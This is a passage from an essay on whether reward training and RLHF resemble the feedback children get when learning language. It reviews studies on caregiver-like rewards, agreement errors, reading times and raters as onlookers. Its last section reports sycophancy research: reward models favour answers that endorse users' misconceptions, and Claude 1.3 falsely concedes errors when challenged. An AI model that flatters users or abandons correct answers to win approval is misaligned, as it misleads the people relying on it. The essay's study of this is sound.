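| Reply on the same topic | −0.092 | −0.061 |

All the changes except those for acknowledgements were statistically significant. They were modest but useful. For example, if 70 per cent of a model's utterances were grammatical to begin with, an increase of 0.077, or 7.7 percentage points, would remove about a quarter of its errors.

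Models pretrained on only 100,000 words gave erratic results and produced many non-words, which suggests that a learner needs some amount of language before these rewards have a consistent effect. Both the helpful and the harmful effects were mostly smaller at 10 million words than at 1 million. More pretraining may make a model harder to change, for better or worse. Having fewer errors left to correct could explain the smaller benefits, but not the smaller harms.

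Acknowledgements probably helped little because people often say "okay" to ungrammatical sentences. Frame reuse helped most. Liu and colleagues attribute this to adults' tendency to reuse grammatical frames. They cite a study of real families (Fusaroli and colleagues, 2023) in which caregivers' reuse of children's sentence structure predicted later growth in a measure of the children's grammar.

But frame reuse might also work without anyone responding to the child. Adults often say things like "that is a duck", so a child's utterance with the same frame would share pairs of word types even with an adult sentence picked at random from another conversation. The reward model could therefore have learned which frames are common in adult speech, information the learner already had access to in pretraining. After training with this reward, the learner's output included "so that is a duck", "he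 is a turtle" and "i am a monkey", which are correct but rather alike.

To test whether the benefit comes from caregivers' reactions to particular utterances, researchers could pair each child's utterance with a response to a different child and train a new reward model on the shuffled data. Any remaining benefit couldn't come from those reactions. Goldstein, King and West's babbling experiment used mistimed smiles for the same purpose.

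### Why staying on topic made grammar worse

The reward for on-topic caregiver replies did the most damage, even though such replies seem like good evidence that the caregiver has understood. Liu and colleagues suggest that recasts caused this, because a recast such as "yes, he is a lion" stays on the topic of "he a lion" and so rewards the error. In their published samples, the model trained on this reward produces "he a lion", "what is big truck?" and "a big flower red."

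The recast explanation is plausible but untested, and there is a simpler one. Two sentences about lions are close in meaning because both contain the word "lion", and small words like "is" and "the" add little. A reward for closeness in meaning might therefore favour nouns and verbs over these small words. Liu and colleagues did find that the model used more content words after this training. Removing recasts from the data before training the reward model would help to decide between the explanations, since the damage should largely disappear if recasts caused it.

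Warm replies made the model's utterances longer, as one might expect if parents are more delighted by long sentences than by short ones. Although longer sentences give more chances for error, length alone shouldn't explain why the utterances were less grammatical, because the estimates adjust for length.

Liu and colleagues built every reward model from DeBERTa, a language model already trained on a large body of text, so it is hard to say how much of the reward models' grammar came from caregivers. A child who hears "hm?" has to discover that missing subjects are a category worth watching, whereas DeBERTa probably had such categories from the start. But the caregivers' responses must have contributed something, because two of the rewards made the learner's grammar worse, and every reward should have improved it if only DeBERTa's knowledge of English mattered. DeBERTa could still have made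 the useful patterns in those responses much easier to find than they would be for a child.

### Better sentences, the same test scores

None of the caregiver-like rewards reliably raised the scores of Liu and colleagues' models on BLiMP or Zorro. The researchers also tried an artificial reward, using a reward model trained on the benchmarks' own sentence pairs to tell grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. This reward raised the scores and made the models' free output more grammatical. Because the reward was based on the test materials, the higher scores are poor evidence that a learner can generalise, and the researchers intended it only as an upper bound. The result does show that fine-tuning with rewards can change the scores when the reward targets the right errors.

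A reward can raise the share of a model's sentences that are grammatical without teaching it any grammar. Suppose half of a model's sentences are simple ones like "that is a duck", of which 80 per cent are grammatical, and half are harder ones, of which only 40 per cent are. Overall, 60 per cent of its output is grammatical. If a reward then doubles the probability of every simple sentence relative to the harder ones, including the simple sentences with mistakes, simple sentences make up two-thirds of the output and the grammatical share rises to 67 per cent. The model still makes the same mistakes in harder sentences. A minimal-pair test would show no change, because the relative probability of the right and wrong versions of each sentence is the same as before.

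The frame-reuse samples make it a real possibility that the models made fewer mistakes by avoiding difficult sentences. Children might do this too, and a parent could easily take it for progress.

Minimal-pair tests can also miss learning. Suppose a model produces "he is a lion" four times as often as "he a lion", and a reward raises this to nine times as often. The error rate falls from 20 per cent to 10, which would be considerable progress in a three-year-old, but the score on that pair doesn't change because the model was already more likely to produce the correct version.

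The tests may also cover the wrong errors. Many of children's errors are omissions, and Fourtassi points out that BLiMP and Zorro don't target these. The reward acts directly on what the learner says, so it is most likely to correct errors that the learner often makes. It is unlikely to improve the model's judgement of "the dog in the park are jumping" if the model rarely produces sentences like that.

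Liu and colleagues take the unchanged scores seriously, because minimal pairs test a model on sentences unlike those it was rewarded for. They say the scores suggest that the rewards did not improve the model's grammar in general, at least as these benchmarks measure it, but that it is too early to conclude this. They propose collecting the errors that children and models make and building tests around them.

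Such a test could give both copies of a model the same openings, so that neither could switch to easier topics. It could also use words and sentence frames that the rewarded copy had never produced in training. If the rewarded copy still left out fewer verbs, avoidance wouldn't explain the improvement. Until someone runs such a test, the results are good evidence that caregiver-like rewards change a model's output, but weak evidence that they teach it new grammar.

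### Rewards for being understood

In *Wanting to be Understood*, Xu, Ralston and colleagues (2025) pretrained a language model with fewer than 3 million weights on about 725,000 words that parents said to infants up to a year old. The model then had 25-turn conversations with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which played an average parent in about 200 scenes, such as a morning game with fabric squares and water beads. The imagined child's age rose from 12 to 36 months during training.

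Gemini also provided the reward. In a separate prompt, the researchers told it to act as a teacher watching a parent talk with a 12-month-old, and to rate from 0 to 100 how intelligible the child's last utterance was. They chose a teacher to avoid inflated scores. Ungrammatical utterances could score well if their meaning was clear, while repetitive ones lost points. The parent's replies kept the conversation going, but the reward came from the observing teacher, so this part of the experiment is closer to a rater's work than to a caregiver's.

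The design also resembles family conversation more closely than the experiments based on old transcripts do. The learner's weights changed after every five utterances, and the conversation then continued with the updated learner, so what it had learned could affect what the parent said next.

The learner's intelligibility scores rose by roughly 12 points over about 4,000 rounds of training. Gemini provided both the training reward and these scores, so the learner may partly have learned to produce whatever Gemini rates highly. Xu and colleagues compared Gemini's ratings of 125 utterances with GPT-4's and found a correlation of 0.57. The two models agree to some extent, but they could share biases that parents don't have.

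Tests of grammar and meaning showed no consistent improvement. One was the "wug" test, which checks whether a learner can apply a rule to an invented word, as in "This is a wug. Now there is another one. There are two wugs." The learner got 5 of 11 items right before the conversations and 4 afterwards, about what guessing would give. In another test, it had to find the odd word out among three, such as "banana" with "mommy" and "baby". Its accuracy rose from 51.02 to 52.04 per cent, or one more correct answer out of 98.

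Xu and colleagues conclude that interaction may matter more for pragmatics, such as being clear in context, than for the structure of language. Their experiment supports this only weakly, because the reward didn't require grammatical sentences. If "want ball" can earn the full reward, a learner has no incentive to produce "I want the ball".

They also conclude that children learn through interaction, because the learner's utterances became more similar to those of real 20-month-olds. The change was consistent but small. Over 4,000 rounds, similarity rose by about 0.05 on one measure and 0.005 on another, assuming both use the usual scale, on which identical texts score 1. Many kinds of training could make a small model's speech simpler, and simple speech resembles a toddler's. The result is compatible with children learning from the wish to be understood, but it would be stronger evidence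 if a different kind of training had failed to produce the same resemblance.

Intelligibility can also be rewarded without a grader. In *Towards developmentally plausible rewards*, Stöpler and colleagues (2025) had the learner summarise a text for a listener, who then tried to answer questions from the summary. The reward depended on the listener's answers, so the learner benefited from conveying information rather than from sounding clear. Training collapsed when the learner started from scratch, probably because a learner that produces gibberish almost never helps the listener and so gets almost no reward to learn from. Liu and colleagues list this study among several in which interactive training struggled to improve minimal-pair scores.

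An earlier experiment by Ma and colleagues started with an untrained learner and avoided the collapse. Three of every four training steps were ordinary text prediction. In the fourth, the learner copied a teacher's sentence and also received a reward for a sentence it produced itself.

The reward itself was an unusual one, because it depended on the learner's age. Ma and colleagues trained a model to guess from a piece of text how many training steps its author had completed. If the text looks typical of step $\hat{n}$ and the learner is at step $n$, then

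$$r = \log\frac{\hat{n}}{n}.$$

A learner gets a positive reward if its writing at step 500 is typical of step 5,000, and an equally large negative reward if it still writes that way at step 50,000. This resembles Skinner's conjecture that adults gradually raise their standards. Parents' explicit approval doesn't follow that pattern, but a parent who accepts "need milk" from a two-year-old might well stop accepting it by the time the child is six.

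Ma and colleagues also found that learning was closely related to how often the learner had used a word in its own attempts, which they interpret as the benefit of practice. The experiment shows that attempts and examples work well together, but it measured words rather than grammar. Because the teacher was another language model, it also doesn't show what real caregivers provide.

### From models to children

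The success of these models doesn't mean that children learn by reinforcement, because a child could learn from the same responses in another way. For example, a child could estimate how often "need some milk" draws a "hm?" and infer that something is missing, much as in the calculation with Bayes' rule. To test whether reinforcement is the better explanation, researchers would have to train one model with each method on the same responses and see which develops more like children do.

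The order in which errors disappear would be a good point of comparison, because two methods that both produce grammatical speech might eliminate errors in different orders. Liu and colleagues mention a 2021 study by Nikolaus and Fourtassi, which found that models trained with feedback matched the order in which children acquire several aspects of grammar tied to what they see. A matching order is better evidence about children than higher grammaticality alone, though other methods could produce the same order.

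Children can also respond to feedback immediately, which these models can't. *Communicative Feedback in Response to Children's Grammatical Errors* reports that children's grammar improved in their immediate follow-ups to negative feedback. For example, a child hears "hm?" and tries again within seconds. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, a low reward slightly changes the model's weights, and its next utterance is unrelated. This kind of training leaves out the second attempt, which an account of children's learning needs to explain.

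The learner's mistakes also differ from a child's. Because it has trained only on caregivers' speech, its first sentences resemble a caregiver's. Before any reward, Liu and colleagues' model produced "have you not any other little boys?" and "he is the name of the little girl". Few two-year-olds would say either. But the reward model learned from responses to two-year-olds and others like them, so it must score many sentences unlike any it has seen. Its scores may be least reliable for the errors this learner makes. The learner also loses a point for any utterance shorter than three tokens. This rule is meant to prevent very short output, but it would penalise a toddler for saying "more milk".

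The result for replies on the same topic is the hardest to reconcile with a simple reinforcement account. If children learned from these replies as the model did, parents who paid close attention to what their children meant would be encouraging sentences like "he a lion". But Liu and colleagues cite studies that link such replies to growth in children's vocabulary. A child may take "yes, he is a lion" as agreement about the lion and still notice the "is". The reply would then teach grammar without rewarding the sentence that prompted it.

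Liu and colleagues note that working from transcripts may understate the credit assignment problem, because a child also has to consider its pronunciation and what is in view. But it may also overstate the problem, because transcripts leave out the gaze, gesture, facial expression and tone of voice that can help the child work out what the caregiver failed to understand.

Caregiver-like rewards also omit the most informative part of a recast, the caregiver's corrected sentence. The model receives only a high score for "he a lion".

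## Whether human feedback makes large models' language more human-like

Rewards based on caregivers' responses made small models' sentences more grammatical, but in an experiment by Kristensen-McLachlan and colleagues, a large commercial model with RLHF made more of one kind of grammatical error than an older model without it. They see this as support for the comparison with people, because people make the same errors. Their paper is the fullest published argument that RLHF resembles the feedback people get on their language.

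### Idealised learners and idealised feedback

During pretraining, a language model starts with no knowledge of grammar and acquires it from statistical regularities in text. People track such regularities too, so Kristensen-McLachlan and colleagues begin their argument by treating a pretrained model as an idealised statistical learner, free of many human limits. Meta's Llama 3, for example, trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, and models like it retain vast amounts of their training text. This makes them useful for studying how far statistical learning can go.

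Children also get responses to what they say, which bring their language closer to what the people around them expect. RLHF similarly brings a model's output closer to what its users expect. On this view, children and models both learn patterns from exposure, but also need to be aligned with a community. For a chatbot, that community is typically speakers of contemporary American English. Kristensen-McLachlan and colleagues conclude that RLHF is an idealised form of language feedback.

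They call RLHF "a model of some aspects of language feedback" and say they are "emphatically not" arguing that language models show exactly how people learn.

An idealisation is useful only if it keeps the factor that matters, just as a frictionless plane still has a slope. If RLHF idealises caregiver feedback, it keeps the learner's own output and people's judgement of it, but drops the reply, the shared situation and the listener's need to understand. To show that RLHF keeps enough, one would want evidence that it changes a model's language in the way feedback changes a person's.

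### The agreement experiment

An English verb has to agree with its subject, as in "The dog with the cats is". People sometimes say "are" in such sentences because the plural "cats" comes right before the verb. Kristensen-McLachlan and colleagues tested whether two OpenAI models make this mistake, using sentences and human scores from earlier research by Linzen and colleagues. The models were davinci, the original GPT-3, and text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF.

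Each sentence stopped just before the verb, and the model had to continue with "is" or "are". The subject and the second noun could each be singular or plural, and the words between subject and verb were either a prepositional phrase ("with the cats") or a relative clause ("who ate the cakes"). This gave eight sentence types, and filler sentences were a ninth. For people and for each model, the researchers rescaled the results so that the easiest type scored 1 and the hardest 0. The table shows four of the nine types.

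| Sentence | People | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dog with the cats… | 0 | 0.95 | 0 |
| The dog who ate the cakes… | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| The dogs who ate the cake… | 0.67 | 0 | among the highest |
| The dogs who ate the cakes… | about 0.85 | 0.08 | among the highest |

Across all nine types, davinci's scores had almost no correlation with people's (−0.04), while text-davinci-003's had a correlation of 0.86. But text-davinci-003 was worse at grammar. Its accuracy on sentences like "The dog with the cats is" was 28 per cent, compared with 97 per cent for davinci. Kristensen-McLachlan and colleagues infer that a comparatively small amount of feedback partly overrode what the model had learned from an enormous amount of text and made it more like a person.

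The correlation of 0.86 is unlikely to be due to chance, but nine data points are too few to estimate it precisely. If the nine types were a random sample, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 0.46 to 0.97.

The nine points also fall into roughly two groups. People did badly on the two types in which a singular subject comes before a plural noun, and fairly well on the other seven. A model that got those two types entirely wrong and the other seven entirely right would have a correlation of about 0.96 with the human scores. So the result mostly shows that text-davinci-003 had trouble with the same two types, which is interesting but much less than a general resemblance to human grammar.

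Part of the change could be a general shift from favouring "is" to favouring "are". This would fit the results for relative clauses, where davinci did far better with singular subjects than with plural ones, and the fact that all four types with plural subjects were among the best for text-davinci-003. A bias towards "are" can't explain everything, because it would make "The dog with the cat" as hard as "The dog with the cats", and the two lowest scores both involved plural nouns. But it would exaggerate an ordinary human-like error.

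The rescaled scores don't show how large the exaggeration is. A human score of 0 means only that people found this type hardest, not that they always got it wrong. Text-davinci-003 was 28 per cent accurate, choosing "are" for "The dog with the cats" almost three times out of four. Most listeners would think a person who spoke like that had learned a different rule.

The prompt may also have affected the two models differently. It was based on the instructions given to human participants, including that the answer was "is" or "are". OpenAI had trained text-davinci-003 to follow instructions, whereas davinci had learned only to continue text. Davinci did poorly even on "The dogs who ate the cakes", where both nouns are plural, so the nearby noun can't explain all of its errors.

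### Two models that differ in more than feedback

Kristensen-McLachlan and colleagues describe RLHF as seemingly the main difference between the models, and later as the only thing that changed the second model's weights. The models' history doesn't support the stronger claim. According to *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023), OpenAI built text-davinci-003 from a different base model, code-davinci-002, which it had released for writing code. OpenAI fine-tuned that model on examples to produce text-davinci-002, then used RLHF to produce text-davinci-003. Yutong, answering a question on a Microsoft support forum, relayed OpenAI's description of the GPT-3.5 series as trained on a blend of text and code from before the last quarter of 2021.

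The model text-davinci-003 differs from davinci in its pretraining data, its fine-tuning on examples, and its RLHF. Any of these could have changed how the model handles "The dog with the cats". A fairer test would compare text-davinci-003 with text-davinci-002, or better, with an otherwise identical model trained without RLHF.

In *Human feedback makes Large Language Models more human-like*, the same team (Contreras Kallens, Kristensen-McLachlan and Christiansen, 2024) compared the original davinci, an instruction-tuned version and an RLHF version. They tested agreement, judgements of whether sentences are acceptable, and knowledge of everyday events. They report that the RLHF model was significantly more human-like, including in its errors. The one-page published abstract gives no scores, so readers can't tell how much of the improvement came with instruction tuning and how much with RLHF.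 In 2025 the team still listed the full study as an unpublished manuscript.

Both models are also old, and repeating the experiment exactly has become harder. OpenAI's product page for *davinci-002* describes it as a replacement for the original davinci. Researchers could instead use an open family such as Olmo, whose developers release what others need to reproduce it, and test the same nine sentence types before and after each stage of training.

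Kristensen-McLachlan and colleagues think feedback is unlikely to be why people make agreement errors, since agreement in people depends on complex processes of producing and understanding sentences. If so, RLHF and human processing produce the same errors in different ways. Even a perfect version of the experiment would then show only that text-davinci-003 is a better imitation of an adult speaker, not that raters do for a model what caregivers do for a child. Errors that feedback is known to affect in people would be more relevant.

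### Predicting how people read

Reading times offer a test that doesn't depend on a model's answers to questions. People tend to slow down at words they didn't expect. If a language model assigns a word probability $p$, the word's surprisal is

$$-\log_2 p,$$

so a word with a probability of one in eight has a surprisal of 3 bits. A model whose expectations resemble a reader's should assign high surprisal to the words on which the reader slows down.

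Kuribayashi, Oseki and Baldwin (2023), in *Psychometric Predictive Power of Large Language Models*, tested how well surprisal from 26 models predicts reading times. They first predicted reading times from word length and frequency, then added a model's surprisal and measured how much the prediction improved. The reading times came from two datasets, one recorded by eye tracking and the other from readers who pressed a key to reveal each word.

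They had a reason to expect RLHF to help, since learning through human feedback seems more plausible for a person than learning from text alone. But text-davinci-003, the model from the agreement experiment, did slightly worse than the base model davinci-002. Its surprisal improved the prediction by 8.91 on the eye-tracking data and 5.83 on the key-press data, on the researchers' scale, compared with 9.93 and 6.45 for davinci-002. (These two models also differ in more than RLHF.)

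The other results were mixed. Meta's Llama 2 models with RLHF did better than their base versions in four of six comparisons based on surprisal. They did worse in all six comparisons based on entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is before it reaches the word. Falcon models, which were tuned on examples instead of with RLHF, mostly improved on their base versions. Kuribayashi and colleagues suggest that RLHF might especially harm the fit with readers, but warn that the model families differ in too many ways to be sure.

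A pattern among base models makes the tuned models look better than they should. Base models that are worse at predicting text are usually better at predicting reading times, probably because large models anticipate words that no ordinary reader would. The smallest GPT-2, for example, scored above 15 on both data sets. Tuning generally made models worse at predicting text, so by this pattern it should have improved their predictions of reading times. But in 32 of 34 comparisons, the tuned models predicted reading times less well than expected of base models that were equally good at predicting text.

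Asking the models to complete sentences in simple grammar helped, but not enough to match smaller base models. *Instruction-tuning Aligns LLMs to the Human Brain* (2023) also found that tuning generally did not improve predictions of reading times, even though its title describes a closer match with the brain. A model can become more human-like on one measure and not on another, so a single experiment on "is" and "are" is a risky basis for a general claim.

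### Predicting what people do

The largest comparison so far is evidence against the claim that post-training (all training after pretraining) makes models more human-like. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) collected transcripts of behavioural experiments with 208,021 participants, who gave nearly 26 million responses. In one experiment, participants saw strings such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" and pressed a key to indicate whether each was an English word. The researchers gave each model the transcript and measured the probability it assigned to the participant's actual response.

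Base models predicted people better than their post-trained versions did in almost every direct comparison. The average difference was 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for models trained to reason step by step. These differences are small, but they were largest in experiments on reasoning and on language. They have also grown. Among Alibaba's Qwen models, the gap for instruction-tuned versions rose from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while the base models steadily improved.

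This is stronger evidence than the agreement experiment because it compares each tuned model with its own base model. However, it doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF, since post-training also includes imitating examples and, in recent models, rewards for correct solutions. One method could make a model's grammatical errors more human-like while the rest of post-training made the model less human-like overall.

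Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on people's responses in earlier experiments. On new tasks, it predicted people's responses better than its base model did, by an average of 0.28 standard deviations. Fine-tuning on records of what people do can therefore make a model more human-like. RLHF instead uses people's approval of responses they did not produce.

In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) tested how well 120 pairs of base and aligned models predicted more than 10,000 human decisions in games of bargaining, persuasion and negotiation. When a game had several rounds, so that players could retaliate or return a favour, the base model predicted better in nearly ten comparisons for every one in which the aligned model did. Aligned models predicted better in one-shot textbook games and in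 the first round of longer games, where people are more likely to do what theory recommends.

These are choices rather than sentences, but they show that "aligning with a community" can mean talking as its members do or talking in ways they approve of. Adults both say "went" and expect a child to say it, so a child who learns what adults approve of will also talk more like them. But a rater may approve of a patient, well-organised answer in complete paragraphs to a question about careers without ever talking that way. A model that gets better at meeting such expectations may therefore sound less like the people who hold them. Binz and colleagues cite a study by Reinhart and colleagues that found instruction-tuned models wrote less human-like text than their base versions.

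### Loss of variety

A human-like model should reproduce some of the variation in how people use language. Preference training can remove that variation even if raters' preferences match ordinary usage exactly.

Suppose 60 per cent of people say "couch" and 40 per cent say "sofa", a pretrained model uses the words in the same proportions, and raters comparing two otherwise identical answers choose "couch" 60 per cent of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, the reward for "couch" is then 0.41 higher than for "sofa". With the penalty for drifting from the original model set at β = 0.5, the optimal model uses "couch" 77 per cent of the time. With β at 0.1, it uses "couch" 99 per cent of the time, so the raters' mild preference nearly eliminates "sofa".

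The calculation counts the community's preference twice, once in the text and once in the ratings. A child could in principle also come to favor the preferred word too strongly, but the child will keep hearing "sofa" from people who say it, whereas the model's reward stays the same however rarely the model uses the word.

Binz and colleagues checked whether this narrowing explained their results. If post-trained models had merely become more certain of the most common human response, they should have picked it at least as often as base models did. They picked it less often, so loss of variety can explain only part of the results.

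Contreras Kallens and colleagues report that the RLHF model's uncertainty closely followed the variation between people, which seems to conflict with the previous finding. Both findings can be true. A model may be least certain about the sentences that people disagree on, which would produce a close relationship, and still be far more certain about every sentence than people are as a group.

### Feedback that comes after learning

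Children get feedback while they are learning to talk, but a model gets it after it has learned to write. Giving a model feedback earlier is hard because reward training can collapse when the model starts from scratch. A critic can therefore argue that RLHF is more like giving an adult employee a style guide than like anything a caregiver does for a two-year-old.

Kristensen-McLachlan and colleagues offer a partial answer in their explanation of the agreement errors. People occasionally write sentences like "The dog with the cats are", so the error appears in the training data and may be latent in the pretrained model, which rarely produces it. Raters may then unconsciously favour answers that contain it. On this account, RLHF "does not create novel behavior but instead amplifies latent potential".

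RLHF is unlikely to amplify agreement errors merely because raters overlook them. A rater who doesn't notice a wrong verb has no reason to prefer the answer that contains it, and should choose that answer half the time. RLHF would amplify the error only if raters liked it or if it occurred together with something else they liked. One could check by looking for such errors in the answers raters preferred.

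Amplification is a more plausible general description of RLHF. *GPT-3.5*, The Decoder's news report on the release of text-davinci-003, quotes OpenAI's Jan Leike as saying that the model "scores higher on human preference ratings without being fundamentally more capable" than its base model.

More recent evidence on reinforcement learning is hard to interpret. In the logic-puzzle experiment by Song and colleagues in 2026, right-or-wrong rewards raised a model's success rate from 6 to 37 per cent, but training could have produced the whole gain by making successes the model already had more frequent. If the untrained model had a 6 per cent chance on every puzzle and could make eight independent attempts, it would solve about 39 per cent of the puzzles at least once (1 − 0.94⁸). Some puzzles are probably easier than others, so the average success rate can't show whether the model gained a new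 ability. To find one, researchers would look for puzzles that the original model fails even after thousands of attempts and the trained model solves reliably.

Amplification describes a "hm?" that leads a child who already knows "went" to use it more often, but not a recast that gives the child a new form. In cases like the first, feedback comes after a good deal of learning, as it does for a language model, so the difference in timing is one of degree.

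Children keep learning from what they hear while they get feedback, and the two affect each other. A child who asks for milk more clearly gets a different reply, which is more language to learn from. In the standard procedure, a model finishes pretraining before raters see any of its answers, so their feedback doesn't affect the text it is pretrained on.

Kristensen-McLachlan and colleagues also cite three experiments by Frinsel and colleagues (2024), who taught people artificial languages with pairs of patterns like "gave the book to John" and "gave John the book". The learners needed to be told whether they were right in order to learn these structures. This is evidence for feedback during acquisition, but it strengthens the timing objection to the analogy. Davinci could already write both English patterns without any rater's help, so GPT-3 did not need RLHF to learn them.

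## Whether a rater's approval signals communicative success

A model that already writes grammatical English can still fail to get its meaning across. When a child isn't understood, a caregiver's "hm?" signals the failure. If a rater's preference gave a model the same information, RLHF would share an important feature with caregiver feedback, even though RLHF comes after the model has learned to write.

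Communicative success means that the listener understands what the speaker meant. Approval is different, because people can understand an answer and dislike it, or like an answer they have misunderstood. But the two might occur together often enough for approval to be a useful sign of success.

### What being understood involves

In an example from Clark and Brennan's *Grounding in communication* (1991), Alan asks Barbara, "Do you and your husband have a car?" Barbara says "have a car?" and answers "No" only after Alan says "Yeah". Clark and Brennan point out that Alan needed to do more than say the words to ask his question, because Barbara also had to understand it. She didn't have to understand it perfectly. According to Clark and Schaefer's *Contributing to Discourse* (1989), people try to reach a shared belief that the listener has understood well enough for their current purposes.

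This kind of success requires a speaker who means something and a listener who interprets what the speaker says. A response can signal success only if it depends on whether the interpretation matches what the speaker meant. This is hard to achieve because the listener doesn't know what the speaker meant. Barbara could tell that she had no satisfactory interpretation, so she asked. If she had misheard "car" as "cat", she might have answered "Yes, a tabby", and Alan would have noticed the mistake. People often discover a mismatch only when someone acts on the wrong interpretation.

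A caregiver's "what?" meets these requirements fairly well. The child wants milk, the caregiver tries to work out what the child wants, and "what?" shows that the caregiver hasn't understood. If the caregiver confidently brings juice instead, the child's protest shows that the caregiver misunderstood.

People disagree about whether a language model means anything by its answers. If it doesn't, a rater's approval can't signal that the model has got its meaning across. But one can still ask whether a rater is right that a summary conveys what the original text says, or that a program does what the user requested, because neither depends on what the model intends.

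A conscientious rater interprets each answer, then chooses the one that seems better under that interpretation, whether or not the interpretation is correct. The choice also reveals very little about what the rater took the answers to mean, just as Alan would never have found out about the cat if Barbara had only been able to press a button marked "good question".

A user who gives a thumbs-up wanted an answer and may go on to use the one they got. But the user can press the button before trying it, and the thumbs-up doesn't show how they understood the advice.

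The person who wrote the prompt is also a speaker, and approval works better as a sign that the model has understood the prompt. If a user asks for ways to regain enthusiasm for their career and the model suggests ways to change careers, the user will probably prefer an answer that addresses the request. That preference is evidence about which answer reflects a correct understanding. Similarly, when a parent asks for shoes and the child brings a hat, the parent's reaction shows whether the child understood. A parent who says "what?" is instead signaling that they didn't understand the child.

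### Addressees and onlookers

An onlooker can judge a conversation without taking part, but an addressee has to understand the speaker to go on. *Referring as a collaborative process* (Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, 1986) describes how listeners usually accept a speaker's description of something just by letting the conversation continue. An addressee who does this too early may later make a mistake, such as picking up the wrong object.

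Schober and Clark (1989) compared people who took part in a conversation with people who only overheard it. One person described abstract figures so that a partner could put a matching set in the same order, and they repeated the task with the same figures. Overhearers heard every word and tried to arrange the figures too, but they couldn't speak. *LVLMs are Bad at Overhearing Human Referential Communication* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) summarises the results. The partners were nearly perfect, whereas the overhearers got about 80 per cent right in the first round and about 90 per cent by the fourth. Overhearers who started listening in the third round got only 68 to 73 per cent right, even though they could pause the recording.

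Raters can be addressees or onlookers. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) describes three sets of preference data. For Anthropic's HH-RLHF, crowdworkers chose the more helpful answer as if they had written the requests. On Chatbot Arena, an open website, real users vote between answers, usually from two different models. For Community Alignment, people in five countries chose among four answers. An Arena voter with a real question is an addressee, and a crowdworker who imagines being the user is playing that role. InstructGPT's contractors were onlookers, since they usually judged answers to other people's requests. If a customer had asked for a note to Sam about Friday, the contractors could have judged whether the note was polite, but not whether Sam would know what it meant.

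Onlookers are particularly bad at telling when an addressee needs clarification. *It Couldn't Help But Overhear* (Madureira and Schlangen, 2024) reports a small pilot study with a game in which one player tells another how to arrange clip art. Three annotators looked at 90 moments from old games and decided whether they would ask for clarification. The original players had asked in half of them. One annotator would have asked 36 per cent of the time and another 85 per cent.

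The three annotators averaged 0.51 out of 1 on a score that combines the share of their requests that matched real ones with the share of real ones they found. Tossing a coin would score about 0.5. The annotators agreed with each other slightly more than chance would predict, but agreement fell when Madureira and Schlangen counted the original player as a fourth annotator. Some of this disagreement may be unrelated to their being onlookers, since another player in the same position might also have chosen differently.

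The finding affects how to read the experiments with small models. Xu and colleagues took their reward from a simulated teacher watching the conversation, so it was an onlooker's guess about intelligibility. Liu and colleagues based their reward for avoiding clarification requests on the responses of real caregivers, whom the child was addressing and who needed to know what the child wanted.

When a language model does the judging, it is usually an onlooker too. Wang and colleagues gave seven models the transcripts and pictures from a similar matching game, in which every human pair had matched all the pictures correctly. No model averaged above 76.5 per cent in any round. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better, but an onlooker still can't ask the speaker which picture they mean. *Seeing Is Not Sharing* (2026) describes dialogue systems trained on fixed transcripts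 as structurally overhearers, so a model can learn from conversations as an onlooker and then have its own answers judged by one.

### Why approval might be good enough

Approval and understanding overlap. Raters will rarely prefer gibberish to a clear answer, and a rater who wrote the prompt can usually see whether an answer misses the point. Brown and Hanlon found that parents' explicit approval depended on the truth of what a child said rather than its grammar, so it is also a judgement of content. In this respect, a parent's "that's right" is closer to a rater's preference than to a request for clarification such as "hm?".

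Being understood affects a rater's choice only if one answer is harder to understand than the other. When both are clear, as they usually are with a fluent model, the rater chooses for another reason, such as accuracy, tone or detail. Caregiver feedback similarly weakens once the child is understood, because a caregiver who understands "need some milk" has no reason to say "hm?". But while the child then gets the milk, the model continues to be trained on comparisons, which now reward it for qualities other than clarity.

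### Approval for agreeing with the user

A rater can approve of an answer because it agrees with their beliefs. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, define sycophancy as a model seeking human approval in unwanted ways, such as endorsing a user's mistake. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from the HH-RLHF dataset on 23 features, including truthfulness and how well each answer matched the user's beliefs. They then used these features to predict the raters' choices and were right for 71.3 per cent of new pairs, about as often as a reward model with 52 billion weights trained on the same data.

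Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer raters preferred. Raters were also more likely to prefer truthful answers, and no single feature changed an answer's chances of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Their approval was therefore some evidence that an answer was true, but it also favoured answers that told users what they already believed.

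Sharma and colleagues also collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. The reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user higher than a correction without an explanation 95 per cent of the time. A correction that explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer scored higher 45 per cent of the time.

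The 95 per cent figure exaggerates the effect of agreement, because the answers also differed in detail and polish. The bare correction gave no explanation, whereas the agreeing answer was the one another reward model scored highest out of 4,096 attempts. Adding an explanation usually reversed the result, so the reward probably depended partly on thoroughness. If raters take length as a sign of care, a padded answer can win without communicating anything more.

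Crowdworkers tended to prefer full corrections to answers that agreed with a misconception, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. They couldn't look anything up, and they hadn't stated the misconceptions themselves, so persuasive writing explains their mistakes better than flattery does.

Sycophancy is a failure of honesty or accuracy, but the communication can still succeed, because a user who reads "yes, you're right" has usually understood the answer. Sycophancy counts against treating approval as a sign of communicative success, since two answers can be equally easy to understand and still earn very different rewards.

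It also affects how a model responds when someone questions its answer. Sharma and colleagues asked assistants factual questions and then replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98 per cent of questions. In Saxton and colleagues' experiment on clarification questions, by contrast, children changed errors to correct forms more often than the reverse. The two tests aren't equivalent, since "are you sure?" challenges an answer and "what?" only asks for it again. But a learner that gives way to every objection can't use objections to find out what it got wrong.

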